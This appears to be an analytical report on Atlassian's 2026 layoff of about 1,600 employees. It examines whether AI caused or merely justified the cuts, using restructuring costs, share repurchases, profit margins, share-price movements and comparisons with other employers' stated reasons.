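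A bottleneck can also lead to job cuts when demand is high. Suppose the company wants 2,400 changes, but its security specialists can approve only 2,000. If engineers write more code, the queue for approval gets longer. The company can train some of them to do security checks, or keep only 175 engineers and save the money.

Demirer recommended making teams smaller, then either moving people to the bottlenecks or creating more teams. By mid-2026, many Atlassian executives also expected smaller teams, and the company considered five or six people the best team size for a new project, according to Forrester's *Atlassian Team 26*, an account of Atlassian's annual conference. Smaller teams need not mean fewer employees, since sixty engineers can work in six teams of ten or in twelve teams of five.

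### The advert for a director of people and agents

In mid-2026 Atlassian advertised for a *Director, Workforce Intelligence Architect*, with a base salary of up to $267,900, to develop rules for "when and where to deploy human talent versus AI capability". The director would also put employees' pay and the cost of running AI into a single model. Atlassian's *HR in the age of abundant intelligence* describes the choice as one between investing in a person and giving the work to an agent "at a fraction of the marginal cost".

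The advert shows that Atlassian was planning to compare people with agents as alternative ways of getting work done, so it did not see AI only as a help to existing staff. But the job was in a team that Prabhakar had led only since April, and the new director was to "build the foundational frameworks" for these decisions. Atlassian therefore probably had no company-wide method for making them in March, although individual managers may have made their own estimates.

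### The data that would settle the matter

Atlassian could answer much of the question by publishing each team's headcount before and after the layoff and what the people who left had been doing. It would also have to say whether AI, colleagues or new employees now do that work, or whether the company stopped doing it.

That list would need a record of each team's output and AI use from at least the middle of 2025. Atlassian already has a system for measuring much of this in engineering, including the hours developers save, the share of changes that fail and the "human equivalent hours" of work that agents complete. Review time and the number of unfinished tasks would show whether the remaining engineers were keeping up. For support, the company would have to publish how many issues AI resolved each month and how long similar issues used to take a person.

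If AI had taken over the work, the teams where agents did the most before March would have lost the most people, and they would have kept finishing as much as before without longer hours or more faults. If Atlassian mainly wanted to save money, the cuts would have had little to do with how much each team used AI, and more projects would have stopped or slowed. The figures on AI use from before March matter most, because the remaining staff may have turned to AI after the layoff to cope with the extra work. The planning documents for the layoff would also help if they include an estimate of how much work AI could do.

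## Costs, savings and results after the layoff

Cannon-Brookes wrote in March that the layoff would "self-fund" more investment in AI and enterprise sales. Atlassian's accounts show the cost of the restructuring, the change in each department's spending and the company's other uses of cash, but they don't show how the company spent each dollar it saved.

### What the restructuring cost

When it announced the layoff, Atlassian told investors to expect a restructuring charge of $225 million to $236 million. By 31 March it had booked $223.8 million, slightly below that range, and it booked nothing more in the following quarter. Severance and other termination benefits made up $170.2 million of the charge. The remaining $53.7 million came from giving up office space.

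Almost all of the office cost was a write-down in the value of leases, so Atlassian recorded it at once but will pay the rent over several years. The immediate cash cost was severance. Atlassian's *Shareholder letter Q4 FY26* (2026) reports that the company paid about $70 million in severance between April and June, nearly all that was still unpaid at the end of March.

### How much the layoff saved

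The memo gave no figure for the savings, but the salaries saved can be estimated from the severance, which averaged about $106,000 a person. If a typical employee received 20 weeks' pay and another eight weeks in place of notice, that average implies pay of about $200,000 a year.

In the March quarter, Atlassian spent about $507 million on R&D, excluding stock-based compensation, amortisation and the restructuring charge. Spread over about 7,500 R&D staff, or 51% of the December headcount, that is roughly $270,000 per person per year. This is a rough upper limit on their average pay, excluding stock, because the spending also covers computing and software.

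A reasonable estimate for salary, bonus, benefits and payroll taxes is $150,000 to $250,000 per employee. Stock-based compensation adds about $100,000, the company-wide average in FY25.

| Assumed yearly cash cost per employee | Cash saved per year (1,600 jobs) | Saved per year including shares |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $240 million | $400 million |
| $200,000 | $320 million | $480 million |
| $250,000 | $400 million | $560 million |

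Even at the low end, the cash savings would cover the severance in less than nine months. The table's savings are calculated as if Atlassian cut exactly 1,600 jobs and refilled none of them, so the true savings could be smaller.

### Repurchases and acquisitions

Atlassian spent $991 million on share repurchases in the quarter of the layoff, compared with $134 million a year earlier. Its free cash flow that quarter was $561 million, and it covered most of the remaining cost with $411 million from securities that it sold or that matured.

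| Period | Free cash flow | Share repurchases | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | $283 million | $450 million | $1,229 million |
| January to March 2026 | $561 million | $991 million | none |
| April to June 2026 | $475 million | $359 million | none |
| FY26 | $1,319 million | $1,800 million | $1,229 million |

Over the year, Atlassian spent more than twice its free cash flow buying its own shares and other companies. Its cash and short-term investments fell from $2.9 billion to $1.2 billion. The repurchases in the March quarter alone equal two and a half to four years of the estimated cash savings from the layoff. Atlassian could have used the money it spent on repurchases to pay for more AI and more salespeople without laying anyone off.

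The savings did not pay for those repurchases either, since most of the 1,600 laid-off employees were on the payroll for most of the quarter. In October 2025, more than four months before the layoff, Atlassian had authorised up to $2.5 billion of repurchases and completed its purchase of The Browser Company of New York (Atlassian, 2025).

There is a good case for some of the repurchases, because they offset the dilution from paying staff in shares. Atlassian repurchased 19.1 million shares in FY26, but its share count fell by only about 10.5 million, or roughly 4%, because the other 8.6 million or so replaced shares it had issued, mostly to employees. By this estimate, about 45% of the $1.8 billion spent on repurchases was a delayed cost of paying staff, and the rest reduced the number of shares.

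Atlassian also bought back its shares at a low price, an average of about $76 each between April and June. In November they were worth about twice that, even after a sharp fall. The purchases turned out well for shareholders who kept their stock, though no one could have known in March that they would.

Another defence of the repurchase is that it is a one-time expense, while a salary recurs every year. Atlassian could not have kept spending $991 million a quarter on repurchases, because by the end of March it had no marketable securities left to sell.

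"Self-fund" makes more sense as a claim about profit than about cash. Share repurchases do not reduce operating profit, but if Atlassian had used its cash to hire 500 salespeople, its operating profit would have fallen by the full cost of employing them. Atlassian had promised investors GAAP profitability, so it could pay for more AI and sales only from revenue growth or cuts elsewhere. The layoff did make room for new spending under that limit, which management had chosen.

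### Spending before and after the cut

Sales spending was growing twice as fast as R&D spending before the layoff could have had much effect. The table leaves out the restructuring charge and compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. The June figures come from the full-year results Atlassian (2026) published in August.

| Function | March quarter | Change on the year | June quarter | Change on the year |
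|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $798 million | +17% | $760 million | +8% |
| Marketing and sales | $396 million | +34% | $389 million | +24% |
| General and administrative | $183 million | +9% | $168 million | +3% |
| Cost of revenue | $242 million | +10% | $238 million | +2% |
| Total | $1,619 million | +18% | $1,556 million | +10% |

The March figures mostly reflect decisions made before the layoff. Atlassian had begun moving money towards sales without a large layoff to pay for it. Some of the growth in both departments came from acquisitions.

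After the layoff, sales spending fell by $7 million between the two quarters, while R&D spending fell by $39 million. Marketing and sales rose from 24.5% to 25.0% of total spending only because the company cut it less. Atlassian may have been replacing some salespeople with others who had experience with large customers, which would not change sales spending much.

Total spending fell by $64 million from one quarter to the next. The estimated savings are $100 million to $140 million a quarter, including share-based pay. If that estimate is right, at least $64 million of the savings went into profit, and other costs could have risen by $36 million to $76 million. The amount available for AI and sales was probably at the lower end of that range, because some employees outside the United States were still on the payroll for part of the June quarter.

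AI spending is harder to find because Atlassian's accounts don't list it separately. R&D includes the cost of building AI products, and cost of revenue includes the cost of running them for customers. The clearest sign of an increase is Atlassian's forecast that its non-GAAP gross margin would fall from 88% to 86.5% in FY27. The company attributed this to growing use of Rovo and the cost of hosting more customers in the cloud. On expected revenue of about $7.4 billion, that drop equals about $110 million a year. Part of that would be ordinary hosting for customers leaving Data Center, which has little to do with AI.

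The same forecast is the best support for the claim that savings would go back into the business. It implied total costs of about $7.1 billion in FY27, up from $6.3 billion in FY26 excluding restructuring charges. That increase of about $800 million exceeds the highest estimate of the savings. However, Atlassian did not say how much of the increase was for AI, sales or other spending, and a company that forecasts cautiously may overestimate its costs.

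For FY27, Atlassian decided to pay its employees more in cash and less in shares, a large use of cash separate from its spending on AI and sales. It expected the change to reduce its non-GAAP operating margin by about three percentage points, or roughly $220 million. That is almost as much as the low estimate of the yearly cash savings from the layoff. The cost under GAAP should change much less, because the company will record a smaller expense for shares.

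### Profit in the June quarter

Atlassian made a GAAP operating profit of $211 million in the June quarter, a margin of 12%, compared with its forecast of 4.5%. Chief financial officer James Chuong credited "real operational discipline", but most of the difference from the forecast came from higher revenue.

On 30 April, Atlassian had forecast revenue of $1,653 million to $1,661 million. At the midpoint, a 4.5% margin meant a profit of about $75 million. Actual revenue was $1,766 million, $109 million above the midpoint, and actual profit was $136 million higher. If the extra revenue had cost nothing to earn, it alone would have raised the margin to 10.4% and accounted for 80% of the additional profit. The share falls to just under 70% if the extra revenue carried the usual hosting and support costs.

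That leaves between $27 million and $43 million from spending less than planned. Atlassian attributed the lower costs partly to slower hiring and partly to lower employment expenses after the layoff. But it had issued the forecast seven weeks after announcing the cuts, so the 4.5% forecast already included the savings it expected from them. The layoff could have added to the surprise only if the people who left did so sooner than planned, had cost more to employ than planned, or were replaced in smaller numbers than planned.

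About $49 million of the extra revenue, nearly half, came from Data Center, where the accounting change was still bringing revenue forward. Some customers also bought earlier than they otherwise would have. Both effects raise revenue in FY26 and lower it in later years.

Without the restructuring charge, Atlassian would also have made a GAAP operating profit of about $168 million in the quarter of the layoff, a margin of 9%, even though the employees it was laying off had worked for most of the quarter. Data Center revenue had risen 44% from a year earlier, for the same temporary reasons.

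Atlassian would probably have made a profit in the June quarter even without the layoff. Without the estimated savings of $100 million to $140 million, its margin would have been about 4% to 6%. For FY26 as a whole, the restructuring reduced profit, because it cost $224 million and the savings had only just begun. Atlassian ended the year with an operating profit of $10 million and, after tax and other items, a net loss of $54 million.

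The savings mattered more to the following year. In August, Atlassian forecast a GAAP operating margin of 4.5% for FY27, which would be a profit of about $330 million. Without savings of $400 million to $560 million, and all else equal, that would become a loss of roughly $70 million to $230 million. The company could have avoided such a loss in other ways, such as hiring fewer people or awarding less stock. Still, the calculation supports the memo's claim that the layoff was meant to make GAAP profitability last, since Data Center revenue was about to fall.

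Stock-based compensation also fell, from $453 million (29% of revenue) in the December quarter to $394 million (22%) in the June quarter. Atlassian expected it to be about 19% of revenue in FY27. The layoff, the move towards cash pay and growing revenue all contribute to that forecast.

### The November results and the outlook for FY27

Atlassian again beat its forecast in the quarter to September 2026. Revenue rose 24% to $1,772 million and cloud revenue rose 31%, according to Ehsan's *Atlassian Says Cloud Growth Is About to Slow More Than Expected* (2026). The non-GAAP operating margin was 32%, compared with a forecast of 28.5%. Under GAAP, the company earned $0.35 a share, or roughly $90 million. dpa-AFX's *Atlassian Swings To Q3 Profit As Revenue Jumps* (2026) contrasts this with a net loss a year earlier. Atlassian also had an operating loss of $96.3 million in that earlier quarter,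 more than half of it from restructuring.

Non-GAAP costs rose again in the September quarter, to about $1.2 billion, which was about $75 million more than in the June quarter. If the change in pay had begun by then, it could account for about $50 million of the increase. The remaining $25 million or so would be spread across AI, sales, pay rises and all other spending, so the quarter's costs are weak evidence of a large new investment.

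Atlassian raised most of its forecasts for the year.

| FY27 forecast | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue growth | 13% | 13.75% |
| Cloud revenue growth | 25.5% | 26% |
| Data Center revenue | -17% | -16% |
| Non-GAAP operating margin | 25% | 25.5% |

Atlassian's forecast margin of 25.5% for FY27 is well below the 30% it achieved in FY26, although 24/7 Wall St. took the forecast as a sign of rising profitability. In August, the company attributed most of the fall to two changes. The accounting change for Data Center had added about four points to the FY26 margin, and the move to cash pay would take about three points off the FY27 margin. Adjusted for both, the forecast is an improvement of about two points.

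Investors paid more attention to growth. For the December quarter, Atlassian forecast cloud growth of 27%, four points below the rate it had just reported. Its revenue forecasts also imply growth of only about 9% between January and June 2027. Chuong said the company was being prudent about the economy and would soon be comparing results with quarters that already included DX and had grown unusually fast. Some customers were also signing hybrid contracts, which assign part of the revenue to Data Center instead of the cloud.

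Ehsan judged the slowdown "mostly mechanical" and saw no sign of weaker demand. Atlassian's record partly supports him, because the company had forecast cloud growth of 28.5% for the September quarter and achieved 31%. Contracted revenue (RPO) rose 44% in a year to $4.7 billion, though it was slightly lower than in June. In August the company had reported strong growth in seats for Jira and Confluence. Eight months after the layoff, its results still did not show the loss of seats that investors had feared.

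### The share price after 11 March

Atlassian's shares more than doubled between the layoff and November, but they seem to have fallen further first. In August, Google Finance listed a 52-week low of $56.01. The shares had closed at about $75 on 11 March after falling for months, so they probably reached that low in the weeks after the announcement. They rose 13.6% after Atlassian reported results on 30 April, according to Barchart.

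| Date | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2026 | about $75 | Layoff announced after the market closed |
| 6 August, at the close | $110.17 | Shortly before the June-quarter results |
| 6 August, after hours | $146.21 | Results published |
| 29 October | $204.10 | A week before the next results |
| 5 November, at the close | $183.29 | Shortly before the September-quarter results |
| 5 November, after hours | $154.00 | Results and new forecasts published |

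The two August prices come from Google Finance and the later ones from Ehsan. Ehsan gives $106.90 for 6 August, but that is below the day's trading range on Google Finance, so $110.17 is more likely the correct close.

The biggest rise followed news of faster growth. SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian stock skyrockets more than 30% as cloud growth roars back* (2026) attributed the August jump to the cloud business. But Atlassian announced an unexpectedly high profit at the same time, so the jump alone can't show which mattered more to investors. The November reaction is more informative because profit again beat the forecast, but the growth forecast was disappointing and the shares fell 16% in late trading. FinancialContent's *Atlassian’s (NASDAQ:TEAM) Q3 CY2026* (2026) put the drop at 17.6%.

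The Nasdaq 100 index of large technology companies had already fallen 7% that day. This may have made investors quicker to sell, but Atlassian's late fall came on top of the day's losses. These movements are weak evidence that the layoff restored the share price. Lower costs probably helped, but the shares recovered after customers kept buying.

Cannon-Brookes also planned to buy shares with his own money. On 6 August he announced that he intended to spend up to $250 million on Class A shares through a prearranged trading plan, which suggests that he thought they were still cheap. The amount was about the same as the low estimate of the company's annual cash savings from the layoff.

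### Headcount and hiring

It is unclear how many people Atlassian employed at the end of June 2026. Morningstar's company profile, *Atlassian Corp*, lists 13,301 employees but gives no date for the count. The profile shows June 2027 as the end of the fiscal year, which suggests a recent update. But Atlassian would also have had 13,301 employees at some point before it reached 13,813 in June 2025, so the count could be old. Google Finance's figure of 14,000 is also undated and too rounded to help.

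If 13,301 is the June 2026 figure, Atlassian had 1,325 (9%) fewer employees than in December and about 500 fewer than a year earlier. Subtracting the 1,600 layoffs from the December total leaves 13,026, so hires would have exceeded resignations by about 275 between January and June. Some of those hires could have joined before the layoff.

Atlassian kept hiring after March, though in August it referred to "moderation in the pace of hiring". On 4 August Ken Exner joined from the software company Elastic as chief product officer for a group of products that includes those for IT service and software teams. He would also work on security and compliance for large organisations, which fits Atlassian's plan to win more business from them.

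One senior appointment is weak evidence about the other jobs. Atlassian told investors in August that it was still expanding its enterprise sales operation, but did not say how many salespeople or AI specialists it had hired, or whether it had refilled any of the R&D jobs it cut. A count of new employees by department would be a better test of the "self-fund" claim than the spending totals, which combine salaries with advertising, software and computing.

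## Whether AI was the reason or the justification

Most of the public argument about the layoff took place in March 2026, before Atlassian published its severance and spending figures. Some commentators assumed that AI was now doing engineers' work. Others suspected AI washing, in which a company cites AI as the reason for job cuts it makes for other reasons.

### Sam Altman and the 1% figure

The term was already in the news because Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had used it in February. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, he told CNBC-TV18 that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", but that there was also "some real displacement". He expected AI's effect on jobs to become "palpable" within a few years.

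The Next Web's article on Atlassian's layoff added that Altman had put AI's share of 2025 job losses at under 1%. He probably didn't say this, since he began the remark Rogelberg quotes by saying that he didn't know "the exact percentage". The figure most likely came from Gizmodo's *AI Gets the Blame for 55,000 Layoffs in 2025* (2025), which reported that employers had blamed AI for about 55,000 of the year's 1.1 million job cuts and called this "less than 1%".

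That is an arithmetic mistake, because 55,000 is 5% of 1.1 million. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics calculated 4.5% from the same data, according to Fortune (2026). NewsNation gives the same percentage and a total of roughly 1.2 million. The 1% claim could be true only of a much larger total, such as all layoffs in the country, announced or not.

Even the correct figure is poor evidence of how many jobs were lost to AI. It comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks American layoff announcements and the reasons employers give for them. Because it relies on those reasons, the figure includes layoffs falsely blamed on AI and misses any that AI caused without the employer saying so.

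Executives may be more candid when they have no layoff to explain. Rogelberg reports that in a survey the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026, nearly 90% of executives in four countries said AI had not affected employment over the previous three years. *Atlassian to cut roughly 10% jobs in pivot to AI* (Singh, 2026) reports that two executives at the World Economic Forum told Reuters in January that companies already planning layoffs would use AI as an excuse. These accounts make AI washing plausible as a general practice. But the survey covered only the previous three years, so it would have missed most of the rapid rise in AI use at Atlassian during 2026.

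An employer's account of AI's role in job cuts can change, as Amazon's did in 2025. In June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff AI would reduce the number of people needed for some jobs. In October, after cutting 14,000 jobs, he told investors the decision was "not even really AI driven, not right now at ...", Gizmodo reported.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, recommended checking whether a company says that AI already does the work or only that it expects AI to do it. He told Fortune that companies usually say they expect it, because "that's what they think investors want to hear". Atlassian is hard to classify this way because Cannon-Brookes wrote in the present tense that AI changes the number of roles but didn't name any work that AI had taken over.

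### Cuts because of AI and cuts to pay for it

Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, separates two kinds of layoff in the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI. What's really going on?* (2026). A company may cut staff because AI lets fewer employees produce the same output, or it may cut staff to pay for AI. His example of the second kind is Meta, which was reportedly planning to cut up to 20% of its staff while committing US$600 billion to data centres and AI researchers.

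Gal lists Atlassian among companies that cut jobs because they relied more on AI, which would make its layoff an example of the first kind. But Cannon-Brookes said the purpose was to "self-fund" AI and enterprise sales, which makes it mainly an example of the second. An engineer can lose a job this way even if AI can't do any of it, because the company would rather spend the salary on computing power.

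In such a case, AI washing would instead mean misleading people about where the money went, regardless of what the company's AI tools could do. Atlassian published no AI budget and spent $1.8 billion on share repurchases that fiscal year, so critics had reason to ask whether the money went to AI. Its best reply is that it was constrained by the profit it had promised investors, not by a shortage of cash.

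AI can also cause layoffs by competing with a company's products. The day after the announcement, the columnist Elizabeth Knight argued in *Tsunami of disruption* (2026) that Atlassian had to cut costs because AI products now competed with its own and might reduce its revenue. She thought AI was both "providing cover for and enabling" the cuts. If she was right about the threat, AI was a real cause of the layoff, whether or not it did the work of anyone who left. But customers were still adding seats in March, so the pressure at that point came from investors' fears rather than lost sales.

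### Analysts and investors on Atlassian

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that companies like Atlassian could use AI tools, especially in product development, to "reduce the resources necessary to deliver their current business". Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, wrote in the Melbourne Institute's *Atlassian hits the AI wall* that AI could "clearly" let Atlassian make its products with fewer staff. He welcomed the job losses as "creative destruction", in which better methods replace old ones and the economy becomes more productive.

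Both men described what AI could do, but neither offered evidence that it was doing this at Atlassian. The best support for their view is the company's survey from the same month, in which its developers estimated that AI saved them several hours a week. Sims's conclusion also depends on the reason for the layoff. If Atlassian cut engineers to pay for AI, the productivity gains he welcomed were still only hoped for.

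Another explanation is that Atlassian had hired too many people. Bloomberg Law's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) named a "post-Covid industry slowdown" alongside AI. HCAMag's *Atlassian’s AI job cuts spark warnings of a ‘chaos tsunami’* reported that some investors considered the cuts overdue "right-sizing".

Over-hiring during the pandemic is a weak explanation for this layoff. Atlassian had already cut 5% of its staff in March 2023. Between June 2023 and June 2025, its headcount rose by about 29%, more slowly than its annual revenue, which grew by about 50%.

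Over-hiring in 2025 is a more plausible explanation. Atlassian added 813 people in the second half of that year, some of them through acquisitions. Then in February 2026 it suddenly froze hiring in engineering and related jobs, cancelling interviews and withdrawing offers, according to HCAMag's *Atlassian cuts workforce by 10% due to AI investment*. Management had evidently changed its mind about how many engineers it wanted. Coding agents improved and the share price collapsed over those months, so the timing alone can't show which one changed management's mind.

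The case for investor pressure is stronger. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, saw the layoff as a way to move money, not a sign of distress. But he said in *Atlassian cuts 1,600 jobs to fund AI and enterprise expansion* (2026) that boards' incentives change quickly once they see investors rewarding companies for a story about AI and smaller teams. Boards had a recent example in Block, a payments company whose shares jumped in late February after it announced about 4,000 job cuts and credited AI.

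Investors rewarded Atlassian only slightly. Its shares rose about 2% in late trading, adding roughly $400 million to the value of a $20 billion company, and seem to have fallen further in the following weeks. Gogia's explanation could still be right, because the board may have hoped for a larger gain. Cannon-Brookes partly accepted that explanation in September, when he said that investors had changed their view of continual hiring.

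Damien Klassen, the fund manager at Nucleus Wealth, thought investors had reason to be worried. Atlassian had always been a company that would "make a lot of money in the future", he told Richardson, and now that future looked less certain. He also thought that by cutting 10% and not hiring, Atlassian might end up with a reduction similar to WiseTech's, "but with a different public relations spin". WiseTech, another Sydney software company, had announced deeper cuts spread over several years. Atlassian kept hiring after March, though more slowly, so the two reductions were probably not that close.

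The founders' explanation of the 2023 layoff also gives some support to a financial motive in 2026. They wrote that a "financially-driven reduction" would make broad cuts, such as 10% from every part of the company, and that theirs was different because it concentrated on particular areas (Atlassian, 2023). The 2026 layoff was much closer to their description of a financial cut, since it removed about 10% of the staff and reached every function. Atlassian could reply that this time it openly listed stronger finances among its aims. Department totals could also hide large differences between teams.

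### Employees, their union and workforce consultants

Professionals Australia, a union that represents Atlassian staff, objected to how the company had treated people. Landymore's *Atlassian Lays Off 10 Percent of Its Workforce* quotes Paul Inglis, a director of the union, saying they deserved "respect, transparency and proper consultation". Atlassian could lawfully decide on the cuts before consulting anyone, but employees who first hear of a plan from a recorded video have little chance to influence it.

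The union had fewer complaints about the redundancy pay. On a campaign page aimed mainly at WiseTech, Professionals Australia calls Atlassian's package "pretty decent" and says WiseTech's is no better than the legal minimum. The page also shows that Atlassian paid its Australian staff a month's salary in lieu of notice on top of the 16 weeks. An employee with five years' service and a salary of A$156,000 therefore received about A$33,000 more than the law required.

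The union demanded "honesty about the AI transition" from WiseTech. It wanted to know how the company would retain employees' knowledge, who would be accountable for the quality of its products, and what would happen if its assumptions about AI proved wrong. Atlassian's staff could reasonably have asked the same questions. Cannon-Brookes later answered the question about accountability, at least in principle, by saying that whoever uses an AI agent is responsible for its work.

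Capital Brief reported that relations with staff had been poor for months before the layoff. According to HCAMag, a lawyer for the American labour board alleged that Atlassian had illegally fired an engineer. The engineer had mocked Cannon-Brookes on Slack while protesting against a "re-levelling" exercise that demoted some staff. Atlassian denies wrongdoing. The case shows that the company was already changing engineers' jobs and ranks in ways that some of them resented, though it has no direct connection with AI.

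Two workforce consultants told HCAMag that cutting staff to buy AI could prove expensive. One of them, Steven McConnell of Arielle Executive, raised the risk that an AI subscription costing $20 to $200 a month per user could one day cost $1,000 to $5,000. For about 13,000 employees, $200 a month comes to $31 million a year, a small fraction of what the layoff probably saved. At $2,000 a month the bill would be about $310 million a year, close to the middle estimate of the yearly cash savings, and at $5,000 it would be $780 million. Atlassian would be more exposed to such a price rise if it no longer had the people to do the work without AI.

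Melissa Jenner, the founder of Actvo, was more worried about what experienced employees take with them, such as their knowledge of customers and of why a product works as it does. Since the layoff, Atlassian has reported two quarters of results that beat its forecasts. That reasonably answers fears of immediate disruption, but the loss of knowledge may do damage later, for instance when an old system fails and no one remembers how it works.

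### How other employers explained their cuts

Block and WiseTech announced their cuts shortly before Atlassian did. The design software company Canva and National Australia Bank (NAB) explained theirs in November 2026.

| Employer | Size of the cut | Stated reason and AI's part in it | Financial condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | About 4,000 jobs, 40% of staff | AI makes it possible to run a company with smaller teams | Profitable |
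| WiseTech | About 2,000 jobs over two years | The era of writing code by hand is over | Profitable |
| Atlassian | About 1,600 jobs, 10% of staff | To pay for AI and sales and improve finances; AI also changes the number of roles in some areas | Revenue up 23%, with a GAAP loss |
| Canva | 1,271 people affected, 22% of staff | Simpler structure and smaller teams; no direct mention of generative AI | Growth slowed for the first time in a decade |
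| NAB | Up to 2,500 jobs by September 2027 | Duplication, competition and a softening economy; AI "did not drive" the plan | Profitable |

Block made the boldest claim. Landymore reports that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had "fundamentally" changed what it means to build and run a company. That describes Gal's first kind of layoff, and outsiders can test it by watching whether Block produces as much with 60% of its former staff. Cannon-Brookes said only that AI affected "certain areas", so almost no later result could prove him wrong. He also had less to explain, because companies often cut 10% of their staff for ordinary financial reasons, while a profitable company needs an unusual reason to cut 40%.

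WiseTech's explanation is the hardest to reconcile with Atlassian's. Both companies employ large numbers of programmers in Sydney and could buy the same coding tools. Yet WiseTech's chief executive said that people would no longer write code by hand, while Cannon-Brookes told interviewers that AI would not reduce the need for engineers. The companies' products and older code may differ enough to justify both views. Each man's explanation may also have reflected his opinion of AI more than any measurement of its effects.

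Canva's business is the closest match to Atlassian's, since it also sells software subscriptions and faces competition from AI tools. Its chief executive, Melanie Perkins, blamed slower growth and a complicated structure, and mentioned only "new technology". But Information Age's *Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff* (2026) reported that AI was changing the skills Canva needed and how it organised its teams. The 22% figure overstates Canva's job losses because it includes people the company asked to move or change roles. EconoTimes' *NAB, Qantas, Canva and Atlassian Announce Workforce Changes* (2026) notes that Canva had not disclosed how many would leave.

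Employers can therefore understate AI's role in job cuts as well as exaggerate it. In February, investors were rewarding companies that said AI let them employ fewer people. A bank that wants to keep the goodwill of its customers and staff has good reason to deny this. NAB's denial may well be true, but on its own it is no stronger evidence than Dorsey's claim.

Atlassian was the only one of the five to present AI mainly as something the cuts would pay for. That made its explanation less dramatic than Block's or WiseTech's and harder to dismiss as AI washing, because Atlassian never claimed that AI could do the work of all 1,600 people it laid off.

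### What labour-market studies can show

Labour-market studies describe averages across many employers, so they can't establish why one company cut 1,600 jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that by June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers, traced the difference mainly to reduced hiring and did not claim that AI had caused it. Their full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), warns against relying on comparisons between companies that adopt AI and those that don't, because adopters may already differ from the rest and companies may act on what they expect AI to do later. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), a summary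 from February, describes falling employment since late 2022 in the main American white-collar industries, even though their output kept growing. It names a combination of causes, including the correction of pandemic over-hiring and automation with AI. Atlassian's hiring freeze in February fits the drop in hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found better than the March layoff does, since the company then dismissed existing employees and said it had tried to keep its graduates. But a single company can differ from the average for many reasons, so the mismatch is only weak evidence against AI as the cause.
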